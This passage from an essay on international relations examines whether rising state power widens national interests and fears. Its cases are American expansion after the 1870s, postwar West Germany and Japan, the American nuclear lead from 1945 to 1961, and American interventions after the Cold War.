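In Sabet's summary of the scheme, a state's strength depends on the scope of its responsibilities, its independence from groups in society, its coherence and its ability to raise resources. The American state became stronger by these measures from the late 1870s. Reformers replaced some political appointees with professional civil servants, the presidency gained power relative to Congress, and the foreign service and armed forces grew. Industrialisation at home created most of the pressure for these changes. By the middle of the 1890s, a president could often bypass Congress or push it into acting.

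Zakaria also found that leaders noticed their country's growing power suddenly rather than gradually, and that crises and wars impressed them more than statistics did. The easy victory over Spain made the country's power clear to them after decades of economic growth had failed to. Friedberg similarly found that British officials were slow to notice their country's decline.

### Strength or insecurity

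Zakaria tested his theory against defensive realism, which holds that states want security above all and expand when something threatens them. In *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, a review of Zakaria's book, the historian Robert Beisner describes the difference as one between nations that expand "when they can" and nations that expand when they must.

Defensive realism explained American behaviour poorly. Zakaria found that the United States usually reduced its interests when it met real threats, while "greater security bred greater activism and expansion", as Rose quotes him. According to Sabet, state-centred realism better explained fifteen of the 22 early opportunities and defensive realism two, with five unclear.

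If Zakaria is right, American leaders enlarged their aims because they had the power to do so, and fear had little to do with it. The country expanded most when it was safest. This supports the claim that strong states seek more, but not the claim that power makes leaders misjudge danger.

But the study recorded what governments did and how much danger they actually faced, and leaders may feel threatened without good reason. Zakaria called security a "malleable concept" (quoted in the Mises Review) because governments can describe almost anything as a security need, so he looked for threats that an outsider could recognise. That is a sensible way to test defensive realism, but it leaves out an admiral who sincerely exaggerated German designs on the Caribbean. Perceived threat could therefore have risen with American power without appearing in his results.

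Some fear did follow expansion. By 1907, Beisner writes, President Theodore Roosevelt considered the Philippines the "heel of Achilles" of American policy in eastern Asia. Ten years earlier, the United States had owned nothing there that an enemy could take. Now it held islands thousands of miles from California and much closer to Japan, whose navy had recently destroyed most of Russia's. Roosevelt's concern was accurate, since the United States had expanded while it was safe and so acquired territory to defend.

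### Objections to the American evidence

Beisner disputes some of Zakaria's coding. Zakaria counted Seward's handling of the French army in Mexico as a retreat, although Seward waited, kept up the pressure and saw the French leave. Zakaria also thought Washington backed down in the Venezuelan crisis of 1895 to 1896, which is odd, because Britain accepted arbitration under American pressure. Recoding both would make them cases of the United States standing up to European powers close to home, as defensive realism expects. Changing two of the 54 cases would not reverse the result, but it would make it less lopsided.

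Beisner also doubts that capacity explains as much as Zakaria thinks. He argues that if President William McKinley expanded simply because he discovered that he could, one might as well explain the Vietnam War by the soldiers and transport planes available to Kennedy and Johnson. Presidents Carter and Reagan commanded much the same state but behaved very differently because they held different beliefs. Beisner sees no reason to choose between state power and threat when both may matter.

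FEE raises the case of James Polk, president from 1845 to 1849, who went to war with Mexico and took California and most of the Southwest even though the federal government was much weaker then than in the 1880s. This is hard to explain with Zakaria's theory but fits Gilpin's well enough. Mexico was weak and next door, and American settlers were already moving west, so even a small government could expand with little effort. A strong central state matters more when the target is overseas.

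Sabet's main objection is that Zakaria's argument is nearly circular. Zakaria says that state power mattered and national power did not, but he also says that the growing economy created the need for a professional bureaucracy. National wealth may therefore have caused the expansion, with a delay. Sabet adds that the Civil War left a huge debt and a tired public, and that Congress became more willing to spend once money was less tight in the early 1880s. Zakaria was suspicious of economic explanations because historians had blamed bad times for both the restraint of the 1870s and the expansion of the 1890s. Sabet replies, fairly, that the same cause can have different effects in different circumstances.

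The counts also have problems. Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines all came from one war, so they are hardly three separate tests. The number of opportunities rose from about 0.9 a year in the first period to 1.7 in the second, but a government with a modern navy and an active president will find opportunities that a passive one never notices, so the list partly reflects the ambition it is supposed to explain. Much else also changed around 1890, including how fast European states were claiming territory in Africa and the Pacific.

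In *Realism and America's Rise*, Sean Lynn-Jones accepts that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power increase, but he is not persuaded by the attack on defensive realism in the book he reviews. His verdict seems about right, because the book has better evidence that power mattered than that threats didn't matter.

### Tests across many countries

In *Who wants to be a major power?* (2011), Benjamin Fordham looked at more than one country and compared three explanations of why some states look beyond their immediate security and adopt the foreign policy of a major power. The first is that potential power, roughly the resources a country could mobilise, is enough by itself. The other two say that a state also needs a trigger, either a growing international threat or expanding economic interests abroad. He examined how states built military capabilities and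 the scale of their diplomatic activity.

Potential power alone did not explain which states took up the role. Threats and economic interests both prompted states to do so, and they seemed to lead to different kinds of mobilisation. Fordham thus answers Beisner's question about why one should have to choose between the two. His results also suggest that Zakaria dismissed threats too quickly, at least as an explanation of a country's armed forces and diplomacy rather than of the territory it annexes.

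*Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) comes closer to testing Gilpin. Markowitz examines whether states use military power more often and farther from home when they have more wealth to pay for it, or when doing so becomes cheaper. The article uses yearly data on the whole international system from 1870 to 1936 and data on individual military disputes from 1870 to 2000. Frequency and distance both varied with cost, as Gilpin would predict. But the yearly data cannot show that the states gaining on their rivals were the ones using force farther from home, because cheaper transport helps every state.

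Many wealthy states never build forces that can fight far away. In *Power, proximity, and democracy*, Markowitz and Christopher Fariss (2018) tried to explain which ones do. They scored every country each year on how much geopolitical competition it faced. According to the record of their replication data, the score combines a country's position relative to other states, those states' economic power, and how compatible their interests are with its own. The outcome they studied was the tonnage of the country's naval ships.

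States in more competitive surroundings tended to keep more naval tonnage. A rich country is more likely to build a fleet if its neighbours are rich and unfriendly than if they are friends. This counts against the view that wealth alone extends a country's reach. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the score measures a country's surroundings, not what its leaders thought of them. Causation could also run the other way if a growing fleet makes other states less friendly, as Germany's did with Britain.

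The kind of power matters too. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that states which invest unusually heavily in sea power operate farther from home and receive more diplomatic recognition. They also argue that because a country can send its ships anywhere, its priorities are harder to read, which leads others to misjudge the local balance of power. The modern navy that Congress funded in the 1880s was the kind of force most likely to create distant interests.

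*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about whether military disputes are more likely between equally powerful states or when one is much stronger than the other.

These studies measure interests only indirectly, through the tonnage and embassies that governments bought. A government may value a distant region without being able to afford a fleet. Surveys of Russian elites have measured interests more directly by asking how far their country's interests extend.

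### West Germany and Japan after 1945

By the end of the 1960s Japan and West Germany had the second and third largest market economies in the world. Neither acquired territory by force or built nuclear weapons. Japan kept its military spending close to one per cent of national output and sent no troops to fight abroad. West Germany had nearly half a million soldiers, but their role was to defend the country under NATO command. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1993 that it was an anomaly for such countries to choose not to become great powers, and he doubted that they could sustain that choice.

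West Germany and Japan are the obvious counterexamples to the claim that wealth makes states more ambitious. But Gilpin would not expect them to expand, because the marginal cost of expansion was enormous. West Germany faced a large Soviet army across its eastern border and had American, British and French troops on its own soil. Japan had the Soviet Union and China nearby and American bases at home. Despite their wealth, neither was strong compared with the states it would have had to challenge.

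They are harder for Zakaria to explain. Both had capable governments that collected a far larger share of national income than the US federal government did in 1900. And if security leads to activism, two rich countries under American protection should have become more active.

Many realists attribute the restraint of West Germany and Japan to American protection. The United States defended both countries and kept the sea lanes open for their trade, so they could buy oil and sell cars without an empire. An essay published by NDU Press (2020) questions why a power that can defend itself would want to take on the security of weaker ones. West Germany and Japan had even less reason to, because the United States was already doing it. Gilpin noted that since the Industrial Revolution a state no longer needs territory to become rich, which also reduces the benefit of expansion.

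This reply is strong for the Cold War, but it partly supports defensive realists. If protection removes the urge to expand, much of that urge must come from insecurity. Protection was also a form of control, because a West German government that tried to act alone would have risked the alliance on which its survival depended. We therefore cannot tell from the outcome whether its leaders felt safe or merely constrained.

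Domestic institutions are another possible explanation for why Japan and West Germany grew without expanding. Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution, drafted under American occupation, renounces war, and successive governments read it as forbidding most military action abroad. West German governments held that their constitution ruled out military operations beyond NATO's area. These rules were real obstacles, but governments overcame them when they tried. Japan passed a law in 1992 allowing its troops to join peacekeeping missions, and Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that troops could be deployed abroad if parliament approved. Institutions can therefore delay a change of policy for decades, but they need not be the main reason nobody wanted one.

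The political scientists Thomas Berger and Peter Katzenstein put more weight on war memory and the antimilitarist politics that grew out of it. Defeat alone cannot be the reason, since Germany rearmed within twenty years of losing the First World War. The defeat in 1945 differed in the scale of the destruction, the occupation that followed and the public reckoning with German crimes.

Germany after 1990 is a better test of these explanations than the Cold War. Unification added some sixteen million people, Soviet troops left, and the occupying powers gave up their remaining rights. Zakaria's theory predicts that Germany, with more power, less danger and fewer legal limits, would expand. Instead, it cut its forces from about half a million to fewer than 200,000 by the 2010s and let its military spending fall well below two per cent of output. Protection cannot fully explain this, because Germany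 had much less to be protected from. Memory of the war and the lack of nearby threats explain it better.

Germany's interests did widen somewhat. Its aircraft fought over Kosovo in 1999, and its soldiers went to Afghanistan. The defence minister, Peter Struck, said in 2002 that Germany's security was also being defended there. But Germany went to both places with its allies, and to Afghanistan after an attack on the United States, so its increased power was at most part of the reason.

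Recent changes in Japan and Germany fit a theory of threat better than a theory of power. Japan's share of world output, measured at market exchange rates, fell from above fifteen per cent in the mid-1990s to about four per cent by December 2022, when its government announced that it would raise security spending to two per cent of output and buy missiles able to strike bases abroad. China's forces grew enormously over the same period. Germany announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces in February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

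### Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Growing power is not sufficient to expand a state's interests. The United States passed up most of its chances to expand for 24 years, West Germany and Japan did so for longer, and Fordham's comparison supports the same conclusion. The claim that growing power is sufficient can be saved by redefining power to include a strong state, a willing public and an easy target, but it would then mean little more than that states expand when nothing stops them.

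A state's interests can also widen without a rise in its relative power. Japan took on a larger military role while its relative economic power was shrinking. Even weak states can have large ambitions. Before 1914, many Serbian politicians hoped to unite all the South Slavs in one state. But a state needs some capability to act on such ambitions far from home, and American presidents in the 1870s lacked it.

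Power makes expansion easier, and that seems to be its main effect. Leaders who already want to expand, as Seward and Grant did, are more likely to try once their government has the means. In most cases of growth without expansion, the target was too dangerous, the gains were available through trade, or the public remembered the last attempt. The evidence for a link between power and fear is weaker. American leaders did not need to feel threatened to take the Philippines, though their successors had to worry about how to hold the islands.

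## The American nuclear lead, 1945 to 1961

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its economy was by far the largest in the world, and its cities had come through the war almost untouched. But its leaders knew that the monopoly would end, and disagreed mainly about how soon. Any fear they felt might have come from holding the lead or from expecting to lose it, and the best chance of telling which is to look at the order of events. Fear caused by the lead should have been high from the start, while fear of losing it should have grown as Soviet scientists got closer to a bomb, and jumped when they tested one in August 1949.

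### Cutting back with the only bomb

The official American warhead counts come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Only outside estimates exist for Soviet warheads, and the ones used here come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list posted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP. The spending figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and the troop numbers from the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003).

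| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | US defence spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP (%) | US troops (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 83.0 | 37.5 | 12,056 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 42.7 | 19.2 | 3,025 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1,582 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1,444 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 1,614 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 1,460 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 3,249 |
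| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 46.1 | 13.2 | 3,636 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 52.8 | 14.2 | 3,555 |

American fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so the 1945 spending came before Hiroshima and the 1950 spending almost entirely before the Korean War. The Soviet column is the least reliable. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris 2013) notes that Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile. CNDP's American figures are also higher than the official ones, with 235 warheads instead of 170 for 1949, but no plausible correction to either country's figures would change who was ahead.

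Between 1945 and 1948 the United States cut its armed forces by 88 per cent and its defence spending by 89 per cent, even as relations with Moscow worsened. It was slow even to build atomic bombs. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, who ran the new Atomic Energy Commission, told President Harry Truman that the country had very few and that none was ready to use. Deteriorating plutonium reactors and the departure of many scientists caused part of the delay, but a frightened government would have treated this as an emergency. Even after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the start of the Berlin blockade in 1948, Truman capped the next military budget at $14.4 billion.

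These cuts are the best evidence from this period against the claim that a state feels more threatened as its power grows. They fit Jervis's argument that a state with a margin of safety can wait, and Truman saw the bomb partly as a way to avoid paying for a large army.

The postwar demobilization is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because any democracy sends its soldiers home after a long war. American troops overseas demonstrated in January 1946 because they were not going home fast enough. The armed forces also remained more than four times as large at their lowest point in 1948 as they had been in 1939.

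### A longer list of vital regions

While the army shrank, officials added to the list of places they thought the country had to defend. The historian Melvyn Leffler describes this in *The American Conception of National Security* (2019), a chapter first published as an essay in 1984. He found that military officers and their civilian chiefs did not expect a planned Soviet attack. They understood how vulnerable the Soviet Union was and thought Stalin wanted to avoid another war. Even so, they felt threatened because of what the Second World War had taught them and how they had come to define their country's vital interests while fighting it.

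According to Leffler, that definition included controlling the Atlantic and the Pacific, holding a ring of distant bases, having access to the markets and raw materials of most of Europe and Asia, and preventing any enemy from controlling them. Planners also wanted landing rights for military aircraft along a route from Casablanca through Cairo and Karachi to Saigon and Manila. In the mid-1930s, most Americans would have thought defending their own hemisphere was enough.

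Planners began the list of bases in 1943 and 1944, when the Soviet Union was an ally and nobody had a bomb, so neither the nuclear lead nor postwar Soviet conduct can have been the original cause. The remaining explanations are the shock of Pearl Harbor and the new American ability to hold such bases. Wolfers suspected that nations which had recently lost a long period of safety would be unusually sensitive to threats, and the United States after Pearl Harbor fits that description. Belgium and Norway also learned, when they were attacked in 1940, that neutrality had not protected them, and they responded by joining an alliance. Only a very strong country could respond by planning bases on several continents, so the shock probably motivated the American response and American power determined its scale.

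British decline extended the list further. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer pay to support Greece and Turkey, and within three weeks Truman asked Congress for $400 million to take over. American officials were mostly worried about political dangers, and an atomic monopoly was not much use against a communist party that might win an election. The College Board's *Cold War and Global Hegemony, 1945-1991* reports that the Italian Communist Party had grown from 5,000 members in 1943 to 1.7 million at the end of 1945.

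The list of American interests was not fixed, and officials did not add every place they could reach. In September 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised that the United States had little strategic interest in keeping troops in Korea. In a January 1950 speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson left Korea outside the line he said American forces would defend. Truman sent troops there at the end of June, but only after North Korea had invaded the South.

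### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. A committee under Acheson and Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments would not need to trust each other's promises, because any country that seized the plants on its territory would give everyone else about a year's warning before it had weapons.

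Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators must be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The plan would take effect in stages. Other countries would open their territory to surveys and inspection early on, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Some writers on AI governance have since taken the plan as a model.

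Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would first agree to ban the weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and would discuss inspection afterwards. Only the United States had any stocks at that point. At the end of December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

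Moscow had good reasons to refuse. The plan would have stopped the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, and if the agreement had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build one. Most UN members sided with Washington, so giving up the veto meant accepting the decisions of a pro-American majority. Inspectors would also have seen how weak the country was. Acheson himself thought the clause about punishment was a mistake, because a vote could not stop a great power from breaking the rules.

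Stalin would probably have refused a more generous plan too. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, he had set up a special committee to build the bomb, and he expanded military research more broadly. According to FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*, the effort used captured German scientists and imprisoned Soviet ones, and spies had already given its scientific director detailed information about the American project in 1944 and early 1945. Baruch's terms still show how a country can try to make a temporary lead permanent. A government that knew its monopoly would not last had good reason to want everyone else's work under control before giving up its own weapons, whether or not it was afraid.

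### NSC 68

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The same day he asked for a review of national strategy because of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), and Paul Nitze led the drafting. According to James Graham Wilson's biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than the previous autumn, when the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China had shaken Washington.

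NSC 68 did not wildly exaggerate Soviet strength. It put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950, 45 to 90 in 1952 and 200 in 1954. CNDP's later estimates are 5, 50 and 150. NSC 68 also put the Soviet economy at about a quarter the size of the American one. Nitze and his colleagues were alarmed because they cared less about the ratio of American to Soviet bombs than about how many the Soviet Union would need to seriously damage the United States. If about a hundred would be enough in a surprise attack, having ten times as many would be of limited comfort.

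NSC-68 defined what the country had to protect much more broadly than George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor as head of planning at the State Department, had. It stated that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere", which implied that every place was worth defending. Kennan had argued that only a few industrial regions, such as Britain, the Rhineland and Japan, mattered. He served the same government at nearly the same time and had seen much the same intelligence. American power made it possible to pay for the broader commitments in NSC-68, but did not force the government to adopt them.

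The National Security Council paper also repeated a list from a 1948 policy statement of things that would weaken the country, including a "false sense of security through a deceptive change in Soviet tactics". A reader who accepted this could treat Soviet restraint as another danger, and would struggle to say what the Soviet Union could do to reassure him. The list also included wasteful use of resources in peacetime, so it was not simply a set of reasons to arm.

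It is uncertain how far the drafters of NSC 68, formally Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), believed their own language. In an introduction to the document, Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Acheson as saying that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. Acheson also admitted in his memoirs that he had made the case "clearer than truth". But NSC 68 was secret, so its first audience was the president and his budget officials.

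According to one reviewer, Curt Cardwell shows that American leaders fought the Cold War more to preserve a liberal economic order than to contain the Soviet Union. Western Europe did not earn enough dollars to pay for the American goods it needed, and the Marshall Plan, which covered the difference, was due to end in 1952. Military aid would continue to supply the dollars. This would make NSC 68 an example of a strong state seeking more and describing it as defence. The economic motive may well explain the enthusiasm for foreign aid, but it does little to explain the nuclear buildup.

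Truman asked how much the paper's proposals would cost and did not approve the paper until the end of September, three months after the invasion of South Korea. Defence spending then nearly quadrupled in three years.

### The "wasting asset"

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) studies how Americans thought about the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954. A wasting asset loses value over time, as a mine does. If the American nuclear monopoly was such an asset, there was an argument for using it before it ran out, and Trachtenberg found that far more people took the idea of preventive war seriously than historians had assumed.

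The idea of striking an enemy who seemed to be preparing an atomic attack predated the Soviet bomb. The historian Gian Gentile traces it in American military planning from October 1945, when the Joint Chiefs approved a report on how the bomb would change strategy. He found that the idea became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never attacking first. Outside government, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of them.

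In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed going to war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

Such remarks show what some powerful people were willing to consider, but not how common the fear was. That is one reason other researchers have used computers to analyse large collections of Cold War documents.

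Trachtenberg finds that in the winter of 1950 to 1951, after China had entered the Korean War, American leaders thought they were too weak for a wider war and took care to avoid one. By 1953 rearmament had made them much stronger, and they were more willing to threaten escalation but no calmer. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race went on indefinitely, the country might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

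The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this went against everything the country stood for. By the start of 1955, official policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

Dale Copeland builds a general theory on this kind of reasoning in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that great wars usually begin with a state that is militarily dominant but expects a deep decline it cannot prevent. Its leaders can choose policies ranging from concessions to attack. Softer policies let the decline continue, while harder ones slow it but raise the risk of war now. The deeper and more certain the decline looks, the more risk the leaders will accept. Copeland thinks Truman's government began to take a hard line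 in 1945 because it expected the Soviet Union to grow and wanted to limit that growth while it still could. In his account, the government did not need to believe that Stalin was especially hostile at the time.

In Copeland's account, strength makes a state able to act, but it acts because it expects to decline. This fits Eisenhower's letter well and NSC 68 reasonably well. It fits the demobilisation badly, since a government trying to exploit a brief advantage would probably not have let its stockpile stand at thirteen bombs in 1947.

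The war never came, which is also awkward for him. Moral objections and doubt about winning were both part of the reason. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union, whose army might meanwhile overrun Western Europe. Whether the United States led depended on the measure, since it was far ahead in bombs but well behind in soldiers in Europe, the continent it most wanted to defend.

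### The missile gap

Eisenhower's presidency shows that a single measure of military effort can mislead. Between 1953 and 1960 the American stockpile grew from 1,169 warheads to 18,638, according to the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, defence spending fell from 14.2 to 9.3 per cent of GDP and the armed forces shrank by about 30 per cent. Eisenhower was replacing soldiers with bombs because bombs were cheaper. Someone who looked only at warheads would conclude that the government was increasingly afraid, but its budget suggests that it was trying to save money.

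In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. *Arms Control*, an Encyclopedia.com article, notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used the missile test as the basis for further claims. He later boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so analysts estimated how many it could build if it tried, and their estimates fell steadily.

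- In August 1958 they expected 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962.
- In February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961.
- In September 1961 they concluded that only 10 to 25 launchers were in place.

The Soviet Union actually had about four intercontinental missiles. American analysts learned this mainly from satellite photographs. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, and by the following summer analysts had clear pictures of most places where missiles could have been. The United States had about 57 Atlas missiles by the end of 1961, going by the deployments listed in Norris and Cochran's *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (1997), so the gap was in America's favour.

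Several groups had gained from the error. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap to attack the Republicans in the 1960 campaign. The air force, which wanted many more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Snyder's account of expansion would predict this pattern. Khrushchev gained too, because a bluff about missiles helped him press the Western powers over Berlin.

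Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs but could not discuss them, and he resisted most of the demands for a crash programme. He led the strongest country in the world and was less alarmed than critics who knew less, so bad information explains this scare better than the feeling of power does. The critics also had one serious argument, which Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made in 1958. American bombers sat on so few bases that a few hundred missiles might destroy them on the ground, and then the size of the American stockpile would not matter.

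The American buildup after the scare is harder to defend. Kennedy sped up production of the Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris in early 1961, before the estimates fell sharply, and continued afterwards. His secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, settled on 1,000 Minutemen. Some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough, but McNamara reportedly said that 1,000 was the smallest number Congress would accept. In October 1961 his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

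Khrushchev learned from the speech that his bluff had failed. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to protect the island and partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The larger Soviet programme took longer. Norris and Cochran estimate that SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, the main long-range types in the early 1960s, peaked at no more than 220 in 1965, and that Soviet strategic warheads then rose from 885 that year to 2,327 in 1970. Much of this increase came from newer missiles that Soviet leaders had approved in 1962 and 1963, shortly after the American acceleration.

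In 1967 McNamara conceded that the United States had built more than it needed because it had planned for a Soviet force that never appeared. He added that each side reacted to the other's buildup. The dates support him, but they cannot show why Soviet leaders decided as they did. Wohlstetter later pointed out that American forecasts in the 1960s usually underestimated future Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet Union also kept adding missiles after it had overtaken the United States, so it was doing more than catching up.

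Olav Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) describes American nuclear policy from Truman to the first President Bush as a continuous search for superiority. One reason was the promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if the Soviet army attacked. A country deterring only attacks on itself could have settled for far fewer weapons. The alliance commitments of the late 1940s therefore raised American requirements for decades, much as the Philippines had given Roosevelt a new worry.

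### Soviet conduct and the Korean War

Defenders of the orthodox view explain most of this more simply, by arguing that Stalin was dangerous. He was slow to withdraw his troops from northern Iran in 1946, demanded a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits, installed Communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In 1950 he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. Nitze had warned that Soviet leaders might become bolder once they had the bomb. The invasion came ten months after their first test, and it made officials who had seemed alarmist that April look prescient.

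The reply is strong for the period after June 1950 because it explains why Congress paid for rearmament that Truman had been unwilling to propose. But Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea partly because he thought the Americans would stay out, and he avoided sending his own army. These decisions fit the view of the officials Leffler describes, who believed Stalin wanted no war with the United States, at least as well as they fit NSC 68. Much of the new money went to forces in Europe and to nuclear weapons, not to the fighting in Korea.

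The timing counts against the idea that the lead itself produced the fear. The United States had its largest relative lead between 1945 and 1948, when it cut military spending and built few bombs. Officials became much more alarmed after August 1949, when the American lead in warheads was still growing in absolute terms but the Soviet Union had gained the ability to retaliate. The strongest demands for preventive war came from people who expected the American position to weaken over time.

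American interests began to widen in 1943 and 1944, when American power was rising but the United States did not yet have a nuclear lead to lose. If they widened because American power was growing, that can explain why officials later saw so many places as threatened, even where they judged Soviet intentions fairly accurately.

The evidence from this period cannot separate some of the explanations. A monopoly can only shrink, so any fear American leaders felt in 1946 could have come from having the bomb or from knowing that others would get it. After 1949 the Soviet arsenal, Soviet behaviour and American commitments all changed within about a year. A clearer test would need a country that was far ahead, expected to stay ahead and had just lost its main rival.

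## The United States after the Cold War

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, leaving the United States without a serious rival. By 2003 the American military budget was larger than those of the next fourteen countries combined, as Snyder (2003) noted in *Imperial Temptations*, and the American economy was larger than the next three combined. Some scholars in the early 1990s expected a united Europe to catch up, but few still did by 2000, so American leaders should have feared decline less than they had around 1950. If strength makes a state feel safe, American leaders should have been unusually calm in this period.

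### Jervis and Kagan

In *Understanding the Bush Doctrine* (2003), Jervis tried to explain why President George W. Bush had adopted a policy of preventive war and American dominance. He thought that Bush's own outlook and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had mattered, but that the United States was also behaving much as other dominant states had. Nobody could restrain it, and its aims had grown with its power. Bush first declared war on terrorists "with a global reach". After the quick victory in Afghanistan, he dropped that limit, and American troops went to the Philippines to fight guerrillas who posed little danger to Americans. Jervis added that a state satisfied with the present tends to expect a worse future and will take risks to prevent it.

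His other reason was that "increased relative power brings with it new fears". This is partly psychological, because when a great danger disappears, people start to worry about smaller ones they used to consider manageable, an idea Jervis took from the political scientist John Mueller. Americans in 2003 seemed to him as worried as they had been at the height of the Cold War, although a terrorist attack, even with nuclear or biological weapons, would do only a small fraction of the damage of a third world war. A dominant state also acquires interests everywhere, so that "the world is the hegemon's neighborhood". The war in Afghanistan gave the United States bases in Central Asia, and Jervis expected them to draw it into local conflicts, much as Galbraith's colonial governors were drawn across one frontier after another.

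Only the psychological part involves a mistake, and Jervis offered little evidence for it beyond his impression of the public mood. Comparing the damage from each kind of attack is also not enough to show that the worry is mistaken. If terrorists are harder to deter than the Soviet Union was, a smaller attack may be much more likely, and someone could reasonably worry about it as much as a larger one.

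In *Power and Weakness*, Robert Kagan (2002) began with a question Europeans often asked Americans: if you are so powerful, why do you feel so threatened? He imagined a man in a forest with a bear. If the man has only a knife, he may decide to lie low, because hunting the bear would be more dangerous than leaving it alone. If he has a rifle, he will probably decide that he need not put up with the bear. In Kagan's view, Americans and Europeans disagreed about Saddam Hussein because Americans had the rifle and Europeans had the knife.

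Like Wolfers's guess about national efforts, the story explains how people act rather than what they fear. Kagan also claimed that Americans are quicker to notice threats, "even to perceive them where others may not see any", because they can imagine doing something about them. He thought that people who cannot remove a danger tend to stop thinking about it. If so, part of the disagreement may have come from Europeans underrating the threat from Iraq rather than Americans overrating it.

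Kagan also gave an explanation that does not depend on psychology. He compared the United States to a sheriff and Europe to a saloonkeeper, and pointed out that outlaws shoot sheriffs. Saddam considered the United States his main enemy, while Europeans could count on American protection. Americans were more powerful, but they may also have faced more danger from Iraq, so comparing them with Europeans is a poor test of whether power distorts judgement.

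### Less money, more interventions

Between 1989 and 2000, American defence spending fell from about 5.5 per cent of GDP to about 3 per cent, the number of active-duty troops fell from 2.1 million to 1.4 million, and the nuclear stockpile roughly halved. As in the late 1940s, the government cut its forces when its lead was greatest, which is evidence against the idea that power by itself makes leaders afraid.

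Still, the cuts were smaller than the fall in danger. Kagan noted that average European defence budgets dropped below 2 per cent of GDP in the same decade. In 1993 the Clinton administration decided to keep enough forces to win two regional wars at nearly the same time, and its planners used Iraq and North Korea as examples. Neither was comparable to the Soviet Union. The planners may have feared two simultaneous wars, or may have wanted a reason to keep most of the existing forces.

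After the Cold War, the United States used its forces more often. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) counts almost 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019, half of them from 1950 onward and over a quarter since the Cold War. Responsible Statecraft (2022) gives the total as 392 and explains that it includes threats, displays of force and covert operations as well as fighting, so a naval show of force and an invasion can each count as one case. Kushi and Toft combined several definitions of intervention and found twice as many cases as there are in the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which researchers had mostly used before.

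A quarter is less striking than it sounds because the other three quarters include interventions from a long period when the country had a small army, so a comparison with the Cold War is fairer. The published shares imply at least 98 interventions in the 29 years from 1991 to 2019 and at most 98 in the 41 years from 1950 to 1990, or about 3.4 a year against 2.4. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compared the two periods directly and found an increase.

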